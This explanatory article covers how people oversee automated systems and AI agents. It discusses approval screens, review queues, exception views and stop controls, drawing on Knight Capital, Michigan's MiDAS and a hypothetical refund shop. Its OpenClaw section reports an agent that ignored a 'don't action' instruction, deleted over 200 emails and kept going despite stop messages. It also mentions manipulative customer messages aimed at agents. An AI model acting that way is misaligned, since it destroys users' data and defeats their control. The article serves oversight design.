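# Human control interfaces for automated systems: review queues, exception dashboards and override mechanisms

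## What a control interface does

A control interface is the set of screens and commands through which people see, approve, correct, stop or reverse what an automated system does. Examples include the autopilot panel in a cockpit and the page on which a bank clerk releases a payment that a fraud filter has held. Office workers now use similar screens to supervise agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, files or payments. Because an agent can send money or delete a file without anyone typing the command, people exercise much of their control over a running agent through its interface.

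Researchers and lawmakers mostly call this subject human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour, and warns that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Much depends on what the interface lets the overseer do. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats review and intervention as inseparable, since a person who sees something going wrong must be able to react. Herrmann asks that an interface let people inspect selected parts of the automated process, show them which actions they can take, and make those actions quick to start, finish or revise.

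### Five parts, and one refund

Five parts perform most of a control interface's functions, and they act at different times. The reviewer in the table is the person who decides on an action or result the system presents to them.

| Part | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | Shows one proposed action, which a reviewer allows or refuses | Before the action |
| Review queue | Lists the cases waiting for a reviewer, with rules for order, deadlines and assignment | Before the action if the system holds the case; after it if reviewers check finished work |
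| Exception view | Shows only the cases or system states that depart from the normal and may need a person | While the system runs |
| Override form | Lets a person replace or set aside the system's decision and record why | Before the action if the case is still on hold, otherwise after it |
| Stop and undo controls | Halt the system, or return it to its state before an action | Stop during the action, undo after it |

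In a hypothetical shop, an agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day. It settles 1,700 without review, and the other 300 go to reviewers over a ten-hour day. Each review takes three minutes and costs $2, while a wrong refund costs the shop $150 on average. The 300 reviews take 15 hours of work and cost $600 a day, so the shop needs at least two reviewers on shift. Reviewing all 2,000 requests would take 100 hours.

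The figures are fictional, but the arrangement is common. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI advises builders to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the same arrangement more generally, with agents making most routine decisions and people handling exceptions, high-risk cases and matters of judgement.

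In one of the 300 cases, a customer's coffee machine arrives with a cracked tank, and she asks for her $240 back. The agent reads her message, finds the order and prepares the refund. The shop has a standing rule (a rule fixed in advance for every action of a given kind) that refunds above $200 need a person's approval, so the agent pauses and sends a request. Toolkits for building agents already support this kind of pause. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of cancelling a customer's order, where the run waits until somebody approves or rejects the action.

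The request is now in the review queue, where a new case arrives every two minutes on average. Under the shop's rules, the oldest case comes first, each case has a four-hour deadline, and a second reviewer takes over if the first is away. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a similar setup: a defined time window, a route for cases whose usual reviewer is unavailable, and a log of who decided and when.

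When a reviewer opens the case on the approval screen, he notices that the customer used a $60 voucher and paid only $180, less than the proposed refund. Refusing the refund outright would leave an honest customer with a broken machine, so he uses the override form to change the amount to $180 and enters the reason, "refund above price paid". Herrmann gives a similar example from a warehouse, where software triggers a reorder and a person can change the quantity or timing of that one order before it goes through.

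After the approval, the payment service sends the $180 but fails to confirm it, so the agent pays a second time. No approval screen could have shown this fault, because it happens after the approval. A shift supervisor has opened the exception view, which lists every order whose refunds exceed its price. The coffee machine is listed with $360 in refunds against a price of $180. Eleven other orders are listed too, all from the past ten minutes and all refunded without review.

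She presses stop, and the agent sends no further payments. Then she cancels the duplicate $180 payment, which the bank has not yet settled. An hour later she could not have cancelled it, and the shop could only have written to the customer to ask for the money back.

### Supervisory control

The shift supervisor does not issue refunds herself. She directs and monitors a machine that issues them, a kind of job that has long existed in industrial control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it supervisory control. One early setting was the operation of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators handle the vehicles' arms and sensors at different degrees of automation.

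The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that a manager gives general directions, which staff turn into detailed actions before reporting back a summary of the results. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also responds to new information by itself, with only blanket authorisation and occasional adjustment from the supervisor. The simplest case given is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

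Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience. In the refund shop, a manager plans when she decides that refunds above $200 should wait, and instructs the computer when she writes the rule. The supervisor monitors through the exception view and intervenes with the stop button. Learning happens, if at all, when somebody reads a month of override reasons and discovers that the agent keeps ignoring vouchers. Monitoring leads to small adjustments almost at once, but lessons take a long time to reach the next plan.

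In his short statement *Automation*, Sheridan counts six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. The double payment suggests a reason to separate them. Twelve overpaid orders could result from a faulty payment service or from fraud, and stopping the agent does little about a fraudster who has another way in.

Sheridan and Hennessy argue that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once, so the system should ideally give her only the information a particular decision requires, in the most understandable form. It should also alert her when conditions may need attention and give some indication of the possible actions or their likely results. This is a fair specification for an exception view, though it was written four decades before refund agents existed. They also caution that how closely an operator checks a system depends on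 how trustworthy it seems to her, which may differ from how trustworthy it is, and that an operator who distrusts it enough will prefer to do the job by hand.

### Approving and watching

If the reviewer does nothing, the $240 stays in the shop's account, but if the supervisor does nothing, the agent goes on paying. A person who must approve each action is usually called a "human in the loop", and one who watches and may step in is called a "human on the loop". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) connects the second role with supervisory control and with the ability to oversee more at lower cost. Usage is loose, though. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* applies "human in the loop" to any arrangement in which the AI makes the decisions and people intervene selectively, which would cover both employees.

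Approval is safer than watching, because nothing happens without a person's consent, but only while that person is really deciding. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) compares a person who must approve every output to a gate, and argues that a gate people pass through routinely provides no oversight. After long runs of harmless requests, reviewers tend to pay less attention and approve by routine, which is known as approval fatigue. Watching avoids the constant interruptions but relies on somebody noticing trouble in time.

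The errors a person can catch also depend on where in the process they check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The coffee-machine refund needed both the reviewer and the supervisor, because the exception view would have shown the supervisor the voucher error only after the shop had paid out the full $240, and the reviewer had finished with the case before the second payment existed.

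Experienced users of agents seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's study of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption, and people who no longer approve each action beforehand have more occasion to interrupt.

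### Four conditions of control

Whether people approve or watch, they control a system only if four conditions hold:

1. They can see what the system is doing.
2. They understand it well enough to judge it.
3. They have the authority and the means to change it.
4. They have time to do so before harm is done.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. If the approval screen leaves out the voucher, the reviewer cannot see the error. If it shows the voucher as an unexplained code, he can see it but cannot judge it. If the software offers him only "approve" and he has no right to change an amount, he pays the $240 even though he knows what is wrong. A supervisor who finds the duplicate payment after the bank has settled it meets the other three conditions but is too late to stop it.

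Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a similar list but split the first condition in two. Relevant information must be available, and the person must also notice it. A warning in the ninth column of a table is available, but the person may well miss it. They also warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

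The means of intervening can also be illusory. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's decisions by default. Even a working stop button may not be enough. Herrmann wants interventions that let the automated process resume, because an emergency stop halts correct work as well as errors. In the shop, stopping the agent to catch twelve duplicate payments also delays every customer with an honest claim.

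Sterz and colleagues do not list time separately. They treat time pressure as eroding knowledge and, in extreme cases, power, since nobody can use an override that is available for only a split second. For agents, there is good reason to list time separately, because an agent may complete an action before a person has read the first notice of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the limiting case, in which an agent does something irreversible before it asks, so the person is notified but has no control.

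Their account also requires self-control and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must be able to concentrate on the task and must want to reduce the risk. The interface can help or hurt here, but if a reviewer is exhausted or has a bonus that depends on clearing the queue, changing the job would help more than redesigning the screen.

Even a capable and willing reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the available evidence. The bias leads people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or to follow the machine when it is wrong (a commission error). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes this distinction from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people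 to attend to other tasks.

Automated suggestions can strongly affect a reviewer's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so the numbers do not carry over directly to a hospital or a refund desk. But the readers did worse even though they had the image, the training to read it and the freedom to disagree.

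## What happens when people cannot see, stop or correct an automated system

When one of the four conditions of control is missing, even an attentive person may be unable to prevent harm. This has happened to a stockbroker, a state benefits agency and the owner of an email inbox.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software made trades that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

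The fault was in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept a running count of the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

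In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The setting would now start the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it would start Power Peg, which no longer had a working count to stop it.

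The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error it labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The information was available but nobody noticed it, which is how Gaube and colleagues describe the first condition of control failing.

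When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not quickly work out where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits, raised no alerts and lagged under the load. By this point staff could see the problem but did not understand it, so the second condition was missing.

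Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and further orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

Knight evidently had the means to stop the system, since it eventually did. But it had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the SEC faults it for this. Stopping a system takes less understanding than repairing it, and anyone who knew that the account was far over its limit had reason enough to cut the connection. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

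### Michigan's MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

For 22 months from October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued findings of benefit fraud without requiring anyone to check them. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of fraud by default. So did anyone who ticked certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to mislead. These findings treated the claimant as having acted intentionally, although the program had no way to determine intent. MiDAS then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount.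 If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took the money from her tax refunds and then from her wages.

Staff could have carried out nearly every stage themselves, but the process did not require them to look at a case before the finding went out. The first condition was therefore missing by design. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised on the project, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the decisions.

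The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency first handled the case | Cases | Share of fraud findings it later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
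| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts put the error rate at 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, when officials had found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). By the state's account, most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so neither percentage shows how many people were entitled to the money.

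The 44% reversal rate in cases with some staff involvement suggests that adding a human reviewer would not have solved the problem. Staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the computer, and often the same misleading wage data. In 72% of the reversals in this group, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose someone earned $6,000 in January and February, lost her job and claimed benefits in March. Averaged over the 13 weeks of the quarter, her wages would come to about $460 a week, and she would appear to have hidden earnings in March. An investigator who saw only the average could not have judged the case properly. The lower reversal rate may still reflect some benefit from human review, but the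 two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

Correction took much longer than the 22 months of automatic findings. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs in the federal case, had moved, and the notices went to her old address. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The deductions continued for almost a year after the shut-off, which shows that stopping new findings left the old ones in force. Her case was not clear-cut, because she had misreported her wages, which she maintained was a mistake, and later signed a judgment admitting fraud.

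The state finished its review in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state agreed to settle a separate class action in October 2022 and that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. Payments were due in the first quarter of 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than ten years after MiDAS began.

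Claimants had a right of appeal, but many learned of the findings only after the deadline, according to the district court, so they also lacked the fourth condition, time. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), however, the appeals court concluded that the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance of a hearing before the state took any money. It ruled in favour of two agency supervisors without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

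### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue could see an agent deleting her email, understood what was happening and had the authority to stop it. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems act as people intend. She had tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a trial inbox for weeks, and it performed well, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

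Yue sent messages ordering the agent to stop, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it while the deletions continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to her Mac mini to do so. She lacked the third condition because she had the authority to stop the agent but no working means of doing so away from that computer.

The story comes mainly from Yue's own posts, and the technical cause is uncertain. Samer, in *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, blames context compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to process at once. According to Samer, this removed the instruction to ask first. That is plausible, but the post is a weak source. Samer also writes that the deletion happened during a live stream, which does not fit Yue's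 account of running to the computer.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Whatever the cause, Yue's instruction could fail because no other part of the system enforced it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that turns the output of an agent's language model into actions. A user's instruction enters the model as text, along with the emails and everything else it processes, and makes some outputs less likely. If the model still produces a delete command, the harness can pass it on, and the mail service will carry it out if the agent's account has permission.

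An enforced limit works outside the model. The harness can hold every deletion until the user presses a button, or the user can give the agent an account that can read messages but not delete them. Yan (2026) opens *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with Yue's case and builds another kind of limit, a program between the agent and its tools that forwards, holds or blocks each call according to the user's rules. The program will hold a deletion even if the model has lost the instruction to ask first.

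A weak point of Yan's program is that it relies on a language model to classify what each tool does. On 100 unfamiliar tools, including deliberately difficult ones, the model's main label matched the human label 90% of the time. If the model confidently labels a deletion tool as harmless, the program may never apply the rule on deletions.

A stop order typed into a chat may not stop an agent, because the model processes it as more text. A proper stop control ends the program or withdraws its access. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's apology after the deletions, which included the promise "It won't happen again", but the promise did not change what the agent had permission to delete.

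### Useful automation without a reviewer

Much useful automation has no reviewer. Lift doors close thousands of times a day without an attendant, and the shop's refund agent settles 1,700 of its 2,000 daily requests by itself. Spending limits, narrow permissions and easily reversed actions can keep such systems in bounds without human review. If the shop's payment service refused any refund above the price paid, it would have blocked the $240 refund on the $180 coffee machine before any reviewer saw it.

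Knight's case supports this argument. Nobody can approve 1,500 trades a second, and Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. The SEC's market access rule requires automatic controls that block orders above set thresholds, and much of the SEC's order against Knight concerns its lack of these controls. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. For some strategies of one trading group, Knight already used a similar control that shut down trading automatically when results breached a set limit.

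Human approval can also be a weak barrier. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went through, and people had approved 133 of them. A "never" rule would have blocked any action it covered, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Approval worked better in a second group, which had to review every action individually and blocked about 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions.

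### When the limits fail

A limit on single actions does not cap their total. At up to $200 each, the 1,700 refunds that the shop pays without review could cost it $340,000 in a day. Knight capped the price of individual orders, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble, and it could not have stopped millions of orders at ordinary prices anyway.

A limit on amounts or speed also does not show whether a decision is right. MiDAS issued its fraud findings under the agency's own rules, and state law set the penalties. A nightly cap on findings would have reduced the number of people affected, but each finding would have been just as likely to be wrong. Findings could be reversed on appeal, but that did not help claimants who had not heard of them.

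Limits can also break without anyone noticing. Power Peg's running count was a limit, and it had not worked for seven years when the eighth server started trading. The shop could have a similar problem if its payment service enforces the rule against refunding more than the price paid but counts only refunds it has confirmed. It never confirmed the first $180 refund, so it would leave that refund out of the total and allow the second. The supervisor could still catch the duplicate if her exception view used the bank's record instead of the payment service's.

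People do not need to approve every action an automated system takes. When actions are fast or numerous, limits on what the system can do often work better than individual approval. But someone must still be able to find out that the limits have failed and act.

Appeals were one place to look for errors in Michigan's automated unemployment system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time even in cases not involving fraud. Judges could reverse a bad finding only in the case before them, but the agency could switch off automatic findings for everyone, and did so four months after the backlog peaked.

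## Deciding which actions wait for a person

Holding an action for review takes up a reviewer's time and delays somebody, but letting it go straight through means relying on automatic limits and later correction. To decide which actions to hold, an organisation can first find out where the law requires a person, then sort the remaining actions by the harm they could do, and finally weigh the time and delay of a review against the loss it would prevent.

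### Step one: find out what the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

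1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The list resembles the four conditions of control, with automation bias added, but it doesn't require any action to wait for a person. As written, it seems to allow a system to act immediately, as long as the overseer can understand, reverse and stop what it does.

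Article 14 requires a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in a crowd by their face. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check if it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, although a false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

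None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The new dates hold even if the standards are late again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

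Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), adding an approval screen would not take a system out of the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a reviewer does not change the purpose of a system or the area in which people use it.

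The Act does have a narrower exemption. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration* explains that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A program that converts CVs to a common format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly could not, even if a manager makes every final choice.

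The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to ordinary software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, so human review may happen after the decision, at that person's request.

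In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produces. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. If the only human review is at the end of such a process, it may come after the legally relevant decision.

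The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act is more permissive than the EU rule. An organisation may automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

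The Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that offer a workable test. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An investigator in Michigan who saw only averaged wages would have failed this test because they lacked some of the relevant data.

California has gone further for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, and if it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.

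An employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. This is stricter than an ordinary approval screen, where a reviewer can approve an output after finding nothing wrong with it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent when her file shows she was on protected leave. The employer cannot then base a dismissal on the flag.

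The statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review expects litigation over it. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in such a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. Employers therefore have a strong reason to record what the reviewer looked at. The law is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

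These rules largely don't apply to the shop's refund agent. Annex III doesn't list refunds, and losing a $30 refund would probably not be significant enough for Article 22. That would change if the shop used the same agent to fire slow packers in a Californian warehouse. If MiDAS had run in Europe, it would have been hard to reconcile with Article 22 from its first day. It is less clear whether the AI Act would also have covered it. Annex III includes systems that grant or reclaim public benefits, but a program that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act.

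### Step two: sort the actions by possible harm

Where the law doesn't settle the matter, four properties of an action help to decide whether it should wait for a person: whether someone can reverse it, whether it has effects outside the organisation, how much it could cost, and how unfamiliar it is.

Actions can often be reversed only for a limited time. The shop could cancel the duplicate coffee-machine refund only until the bank settled it. An action should therefore count as reversible only if someone will usually notice an error in time to undo it.

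An action's reach matters because an organisation can restore its own database, but it cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. Reach also matters for consent, because if a shop's agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person, the customer is harmed by a risk that only the shop accepted.

The decision to hold an action for a person should account for the worst plausible loss, including the loss from many repetitions. Small refunds can add up, so a cap on their daily total may work better than a reviewer who sees one refund at a time.

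New kinds of action should wait for a person until the shop has seen enough of them to estimate how often they go wrong. If the agent has paid 50,000 refunds to credit cards, the shop has a good idea of the error rate. It has no such record for the agent's first refund in cryptocurrency, so that refund should wait even if it is only $20.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published two schemes that sort actions into tiers by properties like these. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of its reliability guidance, lets low-risk and reversible actions run automatically, keeps an operator informed while medium-risk actions run, and holds high-risk or irreversible actions for approval. Under AWS's stricter security guidance, an agent may read without approval, but even a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need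 stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or a check through a separate channel.

Applied to the shop, the two schemes give quite different results:

| Action by the agent | Reliability guidance | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Runs by itself | Runs by itself |
| Add a note to an order | Runs by itself | One reviewer |
| Refund $30 to the card used for the purchase | Runs, probably with a notice to staff | Stricter approval |
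| Email every customer about a product recall | Waits for approval | Stricter approval |
| Permanently delete a customer's account | Waits for approval | Stricter approval |

The difference matters for the $30 refund because the security guidance treats every refund as a financial transaction, so all 2,000 would wait for a person each day. Reviewing them would cost $4,000 a day, and the shop would have little reason to keep the agent. AWS warns on the same page that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

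The security guidance offers a partial solution: a reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it go through. The shop could approve refunds of up to $200 that go to the original card and don't exceed the price paid. AWS says such approvals should be narrow, auditable and easy to withdraw, and it advises against approving a whole type of action without limits. High-risk operations should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. Whether the shop could use such an approval therefore depends on whether it treats a $30 refund as high-risk merely because it moves money.

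For refunds, the reliability guidance is the better starting point because it accounts for reversibility and allows small payments to go through. The security guidance is better for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because anyone who writes to it can try to manipulate it. The shop's agent does both, which is a reason to combine them. A small refund to the original card can go through, but a refund to a new card waits for a person, whatever the amount.

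The agent should not assign actions to tiers, however the tiers are defined. AWS advises against relying on a language model that has read the untrusted content behind the request, since a customer could write a message designed to make a refund look harmless. Fixed rules should determine the final tier, based on the type of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as the frequency of requests, the time of day and recent anomalies.

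The tiers also need to still apply when the system changes. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) considers applications that agents may rearrange while the software is running, for instance by changing which components it contains. The proposed design puts the human checkpoints and the limits on such changes in a written specification, which software outside the agents enforces. Without something like this, an agent forbidden to make payments with one tool might acquire another that the rules do not mention.

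### Step three: compare the costs

The first two steps leave a large middle group of actions, such as ordinary refunds, that are neither harmless nor dangerous enough to settle the question. For these the shop can work out whether a review is worth its cost. The calculation needs six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is wrong | Varies by case |
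| c | Catch rate: share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses | 0.75 or 0.14 |
| L | Loss from a wrong action that goes through | $150 |
| r | Cost of one review | $2 |
| f | False-block rate: share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses | 0.02 |
| B | Cost of refusing a correct action | $20 |

Without a review, the shop expects to lose p × L on the action. With one, it pays r for certain. It still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average through the errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − p) × f × B through the good refunds that he refuses. Comparing the two totals and cancelling the common part gives the cost rule. Review the action if

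p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what he costs. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > (r + f × B) / (c × L + f × B)

The threshold is about 2.1% ($2.40 divided by $112.90) for a reviewer who catches 75% of errors and about 11% ($2.40 divided by $21.40) for one who catches 14%. The table adds an action that could cost $50,000, with the other values unchanged.

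| Loss if wrong | Catch rate | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 75% | 2.1% |
| $150 | 14% | 11% |
| $50,000 | 75% | 0.0064% |
| $50,000 | 14% | 0.034% |

Which actions are worth reviewing depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that 5% of the 300 refunds in the daily queue are wrong. With good reviewers, the queue saves the shop about $970 a day after costs, but with poor ones it loses about $400 a day, and the shop would be better off paying all 300 refunds without review. Sending more cases to the same reviewers after a run of bad refunds makes things worse if they catch only 14% of the wrong ones. The money would be better spent on raising the catch rate or on an automatic limit.

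A catch rate of 14% means that reviewers miss 86% of errors. This is plausible, because wrong suggestions misled the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment almost that often. The shop can measure its own rate by planting known bad cases among real ones. Approval fatigue tends to lower the rate as the number of requests grows, so lowering the threshold to catch more errors can weaken the reviewing on which the threshold depends.

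For the $50,000 action, even a poor reviewer is worth $2, but the rule only establishes that a review is better than none. A reviewer who catches 14% of wrong actions would still let 86% through, at $50,000 each, so the shop would also want a hard limit or a second reviewer.

The same rule can show when a second reviewer is worth the cost. If 5% of refunds are wrong and the first reviewer catches 75% of them, about 1.3% of the refunds he approves are still wrong. That is below the 2.1% threshold, so an equally good second reviewer is not worth $2 on a $150 refund, though he clearly is on a $50,000 action. This assumes the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both look at the same screen with the voucher missing, both will approve the coffee-machine refund. This is one reason to take the word "separately" in the EU's biometric check seriously.

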